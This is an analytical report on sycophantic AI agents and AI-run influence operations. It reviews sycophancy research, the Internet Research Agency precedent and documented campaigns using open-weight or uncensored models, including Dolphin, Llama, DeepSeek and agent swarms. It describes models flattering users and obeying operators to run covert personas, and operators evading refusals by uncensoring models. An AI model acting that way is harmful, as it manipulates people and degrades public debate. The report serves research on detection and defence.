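# Sycophantic AI agents as a tool for polarization campaigns

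## What the claim is and what it would take to be true

A sycophantic AI agent is a chatbot or an automated social media account that affirms what people already believe. Its messages are written by a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. The agent is sycophantic either because the model tends to be or because the operator has told it to be. The worry is that a government, a party or a hired firm could run many such agents at once, and that people who keep hearing that they are right and the other side is contemptible might become more extreme in their opinions and more hostile. If the operator has downloaded the model and runs it privately, no AI company can see this happening.

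### Sycophancy and its causes

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. A wider definition is more useful for politics, where many opinions are neither true nor false. It covers any tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user, whatever the merits of what they say. Researchers have not settled on one meaning. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy, and none of the studies it reviewed checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Some tests give the model a user's biography and check whether its opinions shift to match. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A model that abandons a correct sum under this pressure may or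 may not also endorse a voter's views about immigration.

The usual explanation starts from how developers train models. They begin with raw text (pre-training), continue with example questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often finish with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues write the idealised result as a reweighting:

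new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average weight, e^(β × reward), than the correcting ones, where β is how strongly the developer optimizes the model for reward. To see how often agreement earns higher rewards, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

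The bias they describe is toward the user's views, whatever the user's party. If raters reward agreement with both supporters and opponents of gun control, the model learns to agree with each, which is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people on both sides of a dispute.

A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company thought a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had probably made the problem worse.

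Human approval may not be the main cause, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after preference training, the later stage that includes RLHF. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all three model families, the answers that raters preferred did tend to be more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human approval may have had an indirect effect.

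The origin of sycophancy matters little to a propagandist, because free models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) are already sycophantic when released. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a user states a background and some beliefs, then asks the model to pick a side on a question of politics, philosophy or language technology. The finished models took the user's side about 92 to 94 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral.

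### Obedience to the operator, flattery of the target

The word "sycophantic" can blur the difference between obedience and flattery. An obedient model does what its operator says, keeping up a persona (an invented identity, with its politics and tone) and pushing the operator's line. A flattering model validates whoever it is talking to. A campaign needs both behaviours, and they can conflict.

Suppose an operator sets up a fake account posing as a conservative veteran. The operator wants it to be warm towards one camp and scornful of the other, which a model that flatters everybody won't do without instructions. If it doesn't follow instructions, it will start conceding points to the first liberal who argues back. It also needs to flatter, because an account that only recites talking points wins few friends. In an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, summarised in *What Research Says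 About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a chatbot instructed to validate people's political views made those views more extreme, while one without such instructions had no significant effect. A model's obedience may therefore matter more than its default politeness.

Obedience also depends on the type of model. A *hosted model* runs on a company's service, and the company can watch for abuse and ban accounts. This is how Anthropic caught a business that was using its model Claude to run fake political personas for clients, a case that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used or take it back. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight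 model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses requests.

Uncensoring a model makes it more obedient but not more flattering. Much of the work in a polarization campaign may not even require it, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write a message like "you're right, and nobody ever listens to people like us."

### Influence, polarization and spread

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A polarization campaign is an influence operation that tries to drive groups further apart. Its operator may not care who wins, whereas the operations most people picture try to win support for a candidate or a country.

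"Further apart" can mean two things. Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's view and the midpoint of the scale. Someone who moves from 70 to 85 on a 100-point scale of support for gun control has gone from 20 points off the midpoint to 35. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the opposing side. That same person could stay at 70 and still come to despise gun owners. An experiment that measures only attitude extremity cannot show whether affective polarization changed. For a campaign that aims to stir up hostility, affective polarization is arguably the more important outcome to measure.

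To compare how far operations spread, many analysts use a scale that Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It stays in one community across several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
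5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale is useful because outsiders can apply it immediately with evidence they can observe. But it measures spread, and *Towards A New Toolkit* argues that this suits operations that seek to go viral and fits badly where an operator cultivates relationships inside a community. Agents that work by befriending people fall into the second group. A thousand private conversations that changed a thousand minds could sit in the lowest category. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat wide spread as influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that visibility does not prove influence, and that proof requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done anyway.

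### The precedent: the Internet Research Agency

The tactic of befriending people to divide them predates language models. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company owned by the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, employed people to run fake American accounts before and after the 2016 presidential election. *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) describes efforts to sow discord in society and influence the vote. Oxford's Computational Propaganda Research Project analyzed data that the platforms had given the Senate and concluded that the IRA had set out to "misinform and polarize US voters".

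Some of the accounts posed as right-wing nativists. Others posed as left-wing activists, often Black ones, and joined conversations around Black Lives Matter. Each tried to win over people on the side it claimed to be on. Warren and Linvill, two Clemson University researchers who spent years reading the tweets, wrote, "The professionals don't push you away, they pull you toward them." They gave the example of a 2018 tweet from an account that they identified as Russian. It told a story about conservative Christians who, when asked what they would do on finding out that their child was a "homo sapiens", mostly said they would disown the child. More than 90,000 people retweeted it. Its audience was the educated urban left, and Warren and Linvill read it as an appeal to disgust. The tweet made its readers feel clever and let them look down on conservative Christians.

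Describing the IRA's accounts as "friendly" needs some care. Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021), in *Talking to Trolls*, hand-coded a sample of tweets in which other users replied to IRA accounts or mentioned them around the 2016 election. About three quarters supported the account, more than five times as many as attacked it. But these tweets show how other users treated the accounts, and the researchers note that much of what the IRA itself posted was negative and full of name-calling. The level of support was also typical for political tweets. Their statistical model put it at 70 percent for the right-wing personas and 67 percent for the left-wing ones, compared with 68 percent for ordinary political tweets of the time. The modest reading is that rather extreme fake personas got the same reception as genuine partisans. The IRA affirmed people's identity as members of a group, often by abusing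 another group.

It was also slow. *Engaging with others* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) traced the accounts' life cycle. In the autumn of 2015 they replied heavily to prominent users in the circles they were trying to join. They then spent most of a year gaining followers with a mix of original posts and retweets. In September and October 2016 they switched to amplification, and more than 90 percent of their output became retweets of outsiders, mostly small accounts that shared the politics of each account's persona.

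The IRA is an imperfect model of a pure polarization campaign because it favoured one candidate. The Senate committee found its activity "overtly and almost invariably supportive" of Donald Trump (quoted in WABE's *Senate Report*). Some of its work aimed at the left served the same end. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that it tried to undermine left-leaning Black voters' faith in elections and misled them about how to vote.

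### The threat argument and the sceptics' reply

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., *Science*, 2026) argues that AI removes the limits that human staff put on an influence operation. It describes a "swarm" of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses as they go, need little supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas. The swarm could map a social network, find receptive communities and tailor its messages to each community's beliefs. Because the accounts would not sound alike, they would evade detectors that look for copied text. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

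The danger Schroeder and colleagues stress most is synthetic consensus, in which one operator uses many accounts to create a false impression of wide agreement. People reasonably give weight to what many independent people seem to think, which misleads them when one operator is behind all the accounts. The researchers expect this harm mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and they treat the eventual impact as an open question.

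Synthetic consensus differs from polarization and in one respect is its opposite. In the first scenario, the swarm fakes an agreement that seems to span the political divide. A separate passage describes a polarization campaign, in which the agents feed each community its own version of reality to keep groups apart. Fake consensus could also serve that campaign if it stayed within one camp and persuaded people that everyone on their side had lost patience with the other side.

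Sceptics reply that polarization campaigns are limited by distribution, not content. Partisan text is already plentiful online, and making it easier to produce does not give an operator followers, trust or a prominent place in platforms' feeds. Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the IRA's 2016 content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to illustrate the limits of human labour, but a sceptic can argue that fake accounts would have the same limits whoever writes for them.

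The strength of the sceptics' point depends largely on whether conversation counts as content or as distribution. The IRA's accounts first gained attention by replying to people, which a language model can do in bulk. If patience and friendliness earn an audience, then AI reduces the labour of distribution as well. Their point looks strong against operations that only produce posts, but weaker against agents that talk to people one at a time. Even those agents need people to answer them, and a platform can still bury or remove their accounts.

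### Five links

The full claim is made up of several smaller claims, and it is true only if all of them are. These claims affect one another. For example, an operator who can replace accounts very cheaply has less reason to worry about losing them. Even so, each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Open models can do the work.** An open-weight model has to stay in character over long exchanges, follow its operator and affirm the right people. Laboratory tests can show whether it is able to, and traces from real operations can show whether anyone has relied on it.
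2. **The whole campaign is cheap.** The sum has to include accounts, hardware and staff as well as text. If writing was only ever a small part of the bill, a free model saves little.
3. **It reaches people.** Posts and likes do not count if other fake accounts supply them. The test is whether genuine users read the agents' messages or talk with them, and how many do.
4. **Affirmation makes them more extreme or hostile.** This takes a comparison group, separate measures of attitude extremity and affective polarization, and some sign that the change outlasts the conversation.
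5. **It escapes detection.** Running the model privately hides it from the model's developer, but platforms and outside researchers can still see the accounts. This link is the hardest to test, because every operation on record is one that somebody caught.

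## Operations known to have used open-weight models

No company has a record of how a privately run open-weight model is used, so investigators depend on what operators inadvertently reveal. They have worked from machine-written text that nobody deleted, from public remarks and, in one case, from status reports pasted into ChatGPT by a user linked to the Chinese police. Such evidence sometimes identifies the model with near certainty but not the operator, and sometimes the reverse.

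### The 686 accounts that never answered

In September 2024, Clemson researchers Linvill and Warren (2024) described in *Digital Yard Signs* a network on X that was trying to influence that year's American elections. They found at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, all replies to other users and the earliest from January 2024. The accounts had European-sounding names, and many used profile pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols, soldiers or traditional families. They supported Trump and attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. They also took sides in five Senate races and one House race, criticised a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and defended North Carolina's voter ID law. Many of the other posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary people.

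An account with no audience can reach someone else's by replying to their posts. These accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of whom were fake, yet a typical reply got several dozen views from people reading the thread. Across 130,000 posts, that could add up to several million views. But by mid-September the whole network had received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts.

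The accounts never answered people who replied to them. An account that leaves only one line under a senator's post cannot find out what a reader thinks, agree with it and build on the agreement, as a sycophantic agent would. Some of the accounts' replies will have agreed with the post above them, but the persona's politics determined what they said, whatever the reader believed. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs. They think the operator wanted support for certain candidates to look wider than it was, which is synthetic consensus used for a partisan campaign. The accounts also worked against fellow Republicans in two primaries, posting more than 1,200 times about the Ohio Senate primary, where they backed Frank LaRose, and more than 2,800 times about an Arizona House primary, where they backed Blake Masters. Both candidates lost.

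Linvill and Warren identified the models from prompt leaks, posts in which an automated account accidentally publishes part of its instructions. In May 2024 one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because open models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes falsely say the same. There is much better evidence for Dolphin, the uncensored model the network switched to in June. Some posts began to carry Dolphin's name, and others contained odd remarks about saving kittens and earning $2,000 tips. These remarks make sense only as fragments of a standing instruction that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published on a blog as a way to make the model as compliant as possible.

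The leaks do not show why the operator switched to Dolphin, or whether the operator ran it privately or rented it from a company that hosts open models. The network's output jumped from the middle of June, which may mean that OpenAI's safeguards had been holding the operator back. But the Biden–Trump debate in late June would have given a political campaign reason to speed up with any model.

The leaks do show the model obeying its operator. Many are short notes confirming that a post follows the operator's instructions, such as taking a right-wing view, leaving out Israel, or avoiding gambling and staying under the character limit. The "user" to be pleased in these notes is the operator, never the person reading the reply. The model did not always obey, however. One post consisted of a refusal to write a tweet, followed by a note that this response would save kittens.

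Linvill and Warren are much less sure who was behind the network. They consider a domestic campaign possible and perhaps likely. They doubt one enthusiast ran it, given the number of accounts and the care put into them, and the choice of candidates and issues did not look to them like the work of a foreign state.

### CopyCop and its Llama models

CopyCop, which other investigators call Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counted about 300 sites the network had set up since the start of that year. Most of them posed as local news outlets in the United States, France, Germany and elsewhere. Recorded Future thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU) and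 a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

CopyCop uses the language model to rewrite real news articles in bulk, so that its fake newspapers look like working ones. Of the 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far published only these rewrites. The stories that CopyCop wants people to believe are separate from the rewrites. They use deepfake videos, forged documents and invented whistleblowers, and Recorded Future thinks that the Center and sometimes Dougan prepare them. Recorded Future rates the network's impact as significant, but the wide engagement it describes comes from planted stories that pro-Russian influencers share. CopyCop's reach is therefore poor evidence of what a free language model adds to an operation.

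According to Recorded Future, two uncensored versions of Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model from Meta, are "likely" in use. How much that word can bear depends on which part of the claim one means. For the general point, that CopyCop runs an uncensored model on its own servers, the evidence comes from several directions:

- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's servers.
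- At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models, mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train it on.
- In an interview with French media that June, Dougan claimed not to rely on commercial AI services. The footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware.
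- A login page for software of the kind people use to chat with private models appeared on a web domain tied to Dougan.

Recorded Future calls this general conclusion "very likely", which seems fair.

The evidence for the exact model is weaker. One article on a CopyCop site contained leaked text that gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a small Llama model with a matching cutoff. The closest one had a cutoff of March 2023 by its reckoning, and it explained the difference by noting that a model's output about its own cutoff can be wrong. It then picked the two uncensored versions that were most popular on model download sites. One is a Dolphin model, from the same family that the Clemson network used. Popularity is a sensible guide to what an operator might choose, but nobody has found a trace of either model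 by name. Where it explains this reasoning, Recorded Future writes only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of the two, which fits the evidence better than the "likely" in its key findings.

Although an uncensored model may refuse less often, Recorded Future points out that uncensoring can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions consistently. CopyCop's sites contain examples of this. In one article, the model failed to produce the data format the operator wanted and instead generated a request for clarification, which the network published.

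CopyCop aims to polarize at least sometimes. Its first objective is to weaken support for Ukraine, but Recorded Future says it also tries to worsen political divisions in the countries that back Ukraine. The clearest example is a website that posed as a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence, with its own TikTok account and YouTube channel. CopyCop used it to tell Albertans that the federal government was stealing their province's wealth. Recorded Future is almost certain that CopyCop wanted to exploit separatist feeling there and deepen polarization in Canada.

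The Alberta site affirmed people's grievances, but it gave every visitor the same message and could not adjust to what each one believed. Recorded Future's description of the site does not mention a language model.

### The Chinese police and their status reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company banned and linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one draft, there were 300 operators in the user's province alone, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the drafts described thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics.

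The reports also described systematic use of AI to monitor and profile targets, translate and write. Most of this seems to have involved open-weight models running locally. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if true, the claim describes experiments rather than routine use, and OpenAI did not trace any post to either language model. People who write status reports may also exaggerate to make their unit sound modern and busy. Chinese operators do not always choose Chinese models. In a later case, covered in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, they used ChatGPT to write propaganda against American data centres.

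The case is valuable mainly because the campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians in the names of foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and attempts to stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was plainly about the same campaign.

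OpenAI then searched for the campaign and found that a rare hashtag from the report had been used on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, its posts on X typically drew no reaction, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

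OpenAI can show that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT after the model refused to help, but the evidence does not establish that an open-weight model took its place. An organisation with hundreds of staff may have written the plan itself. AI played some part in the artwork, since one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but the labels do not identify the model.

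According to another of the user's reports, a single unit in the wider effort had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI takes the effects on individual dissidents more seriously, because the reports described people who had lost followers, posted less or given up.

Very little of this resembles flattery. According to the user, operators tried to provoke a dissident named Hui Bo into an argument by posting abusive replies, then filed thousands of complaints with X about Hui's answers. They also spread a fake obituary of another dissident. Some tactics were divisive, such as stoking tensions within dissident communities, and the Takaichi plan would have inflamed real disputes in Japan. But the purpose was to silence critics and punish a politician, partly by creating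 division.

### GoLaxy's leaked documents

The design that most resembles a sycophantic agent appears in leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described the documents in the New York Times in August 2025. They outline a system that builds psychological profiles of people from their social media activity and uses AI personas to engage them with messages suited to their values and beliefs. The system reportedly relied on DeepSeek.

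Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied that it was building bot networks. The documents are evidence of what GoLaxy intended and thought it could build, which may differ from what it ran. A message that suits a person's beliefs also doesn't necessarily make those beliefs more extreme. It could just as well win the person over to Beijing's position, which seems a more likely goal for such a company.

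### Green Cicada

Researchers at CyberCX, an Australian security company, discovered the Green Cicada network in May 2024, when they noticed a cluster of X accounts that had malfunctioned and were all producing the same AI-generated response. CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) traced at least 5,000 accounts, most of them dormant. The system behind them reworded divisive posts by real people as new posts and replies, and boosted other divisive posts by engaging with them. CyberCX judged that the system was still in development and unlikely to have much political effect in that state. It also thought that one person might have built the system and run it on high-end consumer hardware.

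The network argued both sides of at least one American dispute. CyberCX's announcement of the findings (2024) listed both criticism of and support for Kamala Harris among the accounts' themes. Katherine Mansted, an executive at the company, saw this as part of a Chinese turn towards the Russian method of "amplifying divisive views from multiple perspectives". Mansted may be right, but a program that rewords whatever divisive material it finds will end up arguing both sides even if nobody planned it. Because the system was still being tested, it is hard to tell whether its operators intended this.

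Neither CyberCX nor Clemson's later summary names the model. CyberCX thought it was probably a Chinese-language model, and linked the network to an AI researcher with ties to Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, releases open-weight models. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. But the researcher's ties are weak evidence of which model the network used two years earlier, and even weaker evidence of whether it ran the model privately.

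One leaked statement is evidence against the use of an uncensored model. The Australian news site Crikey (2026) reports that some of the original accounts posted that, as an AI language model, they had to follow principles set by the Chinese government. Crikey describes this as part of the accounts' instructions, but it reads at least as much like the standard reply of a Chinese model with its safeguards still on.

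In February 2026 the Clemson researchers reported what looked like the network's return. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. The researchers judge it "very likely" that the network originates in China and uses a language model, based on how closely the accounts coordinated and the structure of their posts. Crikey counted 27 "Australian", 62 "American" and 41 "Filipino" accounts. The accounts' phrasing, word counts and use of hashtags resembled those of the 2024 network, and one account had published a request for a news event to write about. Eight accounts carried information that pointed directly to China. As with the 2024 network, the researchers could not prove that the Chinese government was in charge.

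This second network was better disguised because its operators had stolen all 27 Australian accounts from real people. The accounts already had a history and an average of 650 followers, and a few had thousands. The operators used one to pose as an anarchist in Ballarat who cared about local life and LGBTQIA+ rights.

This network looks less like a polarization campaign than the original. Its "American" accounts posted about the Epstein files and immigration enforcement, two subjects that make Americans angry, but Crikey does not describe them taking opposite sides. In November 2025, accounts of all three nationalities acted together to spread corruption allegations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., a regular target of Chinese propaganda. Others compared Australian food and fitness habits unfavourably with China's. Few people engaged with the posts. ASPI's *X's pro-China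 takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) reports that X suspended the network after Crikey asked about it. Fergus Ryan, the analyst who wrote it, considered the operation small.

### Agents on Chinese open models in 2026

The newest campaigns handed much more of the work to AI. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes operations from Iran, China and Israel that ran on agents, programs that can operate software and finish tasks on their own. The operators built the agents on open Chinese models and in most cases switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, filled them with political posts and coordinated what they said. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed US officials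 and security researchers, who also called the campaigns crude.

The Iranian campaign, which was attributed to the state, targeted Americans. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, describes accounts that posed as ordinary residents of big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers, a real advance on the Clemson network's total of about 16,000, though it is unclear from this figure how many followers were genuine or paid attention. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Three weeks before the Times article, Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had found dozens of fake accounts posing as Americans in an Iranian operation that used AI for memes and political content.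 This may well have been the same operation.

Little information is available about the Chinese campaign. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that officials gave few details beyond the basic method.

Of all these cases, one of the two Israeli campaigns has the strongest evidence about which model was used, because the operator confirmed it. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, used DeepSeek to run accounts that commented on Israel's coming elections. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. The Jerusalem Post quotes Maor Sellek, a co-founder, as telling the New York Times that this was "defensive research and testing" into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only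 about 1,000 worked, and that their comments had not been very successful. A US official instead said that the agents themselves had created thousands of accounts.

Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts. IntelEye put covert political comments in front of real Israelis shortly before an election, whatever its intent. If its explanation is true, it posted on both sides as part of the test, and nobody was trying to polarize anyone. Otherwise the motive is unknown. A client may have wanted division, but there are other possibilities.

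### Scoring the cases

No documented case meets all three conditions of the sycophantic-agent scenario: an open-weight model, affirmation of the people it targets, and an aim of driving groups apart. The second condition would require signs that the accounts validated the beliefs of the people they addressed, not just that some readers already agreed with a post.

IntelEye and CopyCop come closest to using sycophantic agents for polarization, but there is no evidence that either affirmed users' views. None of these investigations documents a sustained, friendly conversation between an AI account and a real person. This may be partly because investigators mostly collect what accounts post. None of them coded the accounts' exchanges with other users, as the Clemson researchers did for the IRA. "No evidence" in the table therefore doesn't rule out that some of these accounts flattered people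 in exchanges nobody studied.

| Operation | Open-weight model? | Affirmed its targets? | Aimed to polarize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson's 686 accounts | Yes: Dolphin, from June 2024 | No evidence; never answered replies | No; promoted candidates and causes |
| CopyCop | Very likely; exact Llama version uncertain | Only by broadcast, on the Alberta site | Partly; weakening support for Ukraine came first |
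| "Cyber special operations" | Claimed trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No; mostly harassment | Partly, as a way to silence critics |
| GoLaxy | Reportedly DeepSeek | Planned to tailor messages to beliefs; no example | No evidence |
| Green Cicada, 2024 | Unknown | Weakly; boosted people's divisive posts | Possibly; posted for and against Harris |
| Green Cicada, 2026 | Unknown | No evidence | Doubtful; mostly served Chinese interests |
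| Iranian agents, 2026 | Yes, according to officials | No evidence | Unclear; attacked one party |
| IntelEye, 2026 | Yes: DeepSeek | No evidence | Disputed; posted for and against Netanyahu |

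## What company takedown reports show, and what they miss

When an operator uses a hosted model, the company that runs it has a record of every request. OpenAI and Anthropic search these records for influence operations, ban the accounts behind them and publish takedown reports on what they found. These reports cover many more operations than the forensic work on open-weight models does. In most cases, hardly anyone outside the operation responded to its posts. Whether this means that AI-run campaigns are not much of a threat depends on how companies make these reports and which operations end up in them.

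### How a takedown report is made

Some investigations start with a company's own monitoring and others with a tip. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian user writing about African politics. A tip from OpenAI led investigators to a Kenyan campaign praising a government minister, one of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

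The investigators then read what the user typed. They see the instructions, the language, any uploaded documents and, surprisingly often, progress reports that operators ask the model to polish for their bosses. Outsiders rarely see such direct evidence of an operation's intentions. Next, they search the public internet for text that the model wrote. A match connects a ChatGPT or Claude account with an account on X or Facebook. From then on, the investigators count followers, views and likes as anyone else would.

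This search misses text sent in private messages and can miss text that someone edited first. Even when it finds a perfect match, the full extent of AI use can remain unknown. Anthropic traced a post with about 2,000 views on a Telegram channel of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova to a Claude user, but it could not tell how much of the output of Sputnik and other Russian state media had passed through Claude.

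A social platform sees when accounts were created, where they log in from, how they act together and who responds to them. It can therefore catch a network regardless of which model wrote the posts. But it does not see the prompts, so it has to infer the network's purpose from how the accounts behave.

Sometimes the two kinds of company share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says that Meta reviewed information from OpenAI and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic websites.

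Cooperation like this still misses activity that neither company hosts. The Russian user who wrote about Africa also seems to have used Google's Gemini. When an operator writes with one company's model, posts on another's platform and then moves people to a third's messaging app, each company has only part of the evidence.

### One prompt, six audiences

"Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users generated posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The posts praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Some appeared under Rybar's name and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

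A user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so AI authorship can hardly explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts were the more likely cause.

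This case is about as close to an experiment as a takedown report gets, but the comparison was accidental. The six tweets had different wording, and the accounts surely differed in more than size. The largest account had about 725 times as many followers as the smallest but far more than 725 times as many views, so follower counts alone don't explain the gap. The case also cannot show whether the model wrote better or worse propaganda than a person would have, because nobody posted human-written tweets from the same accounts for comparison.

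Still, it supports the sceptics' argument that distribution limits these campaigns, at least when they rely on posts. It offers no evidence about agents that befriend people one at a time.

### The campaign against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese campaign against American data centres in more detail. OpenAI thinks the operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and generated comments and cartoons to argue that ordinary households were paying for AI's electricity. Accounts on X posted these alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation itself. It gave a sister campaign about tariffs and technology a rating of 1 on the Breakout Scale.

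In August 2026 X announced a much bigger discovery, a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about data centres, and a Clemson researcher found that most of those posts had received no engagement. The farm's total size indicates what it might have been able to do, not how large the data-centre campaign was. The shared theme also doesn't prove that the accounts X found belonged to the operators OpenAI had banned.

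OpenAI has a reason to emphasise foreign involvement, because it needs data centres and the tariffs campaign was probably part of a network that attacked the company by name. But it calls the underlying debate legitimate and says the operation does not appear to have shifted public opinion.

The posts affirmed a grievance that many Americans already had, but they were broadcast to a general audience. The same group's work on Chinese people living abroad came closer to using a sycophantic agent. The operators invented Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in the United States, and asked ChatGPT to write messages from them to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now living there, encouraging the YouTuber to speak about America's failures. OpenAI considered this a new tactic. It uses friendly messages to get a real person to say more of what they already say, and an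 influencer who responds also brings an audience. OpenAI does not report whether it worked.

### What carried the highest-rated operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published in May 2024, described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. In October 2026, the company's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* rated a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" 5 and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines" 4.

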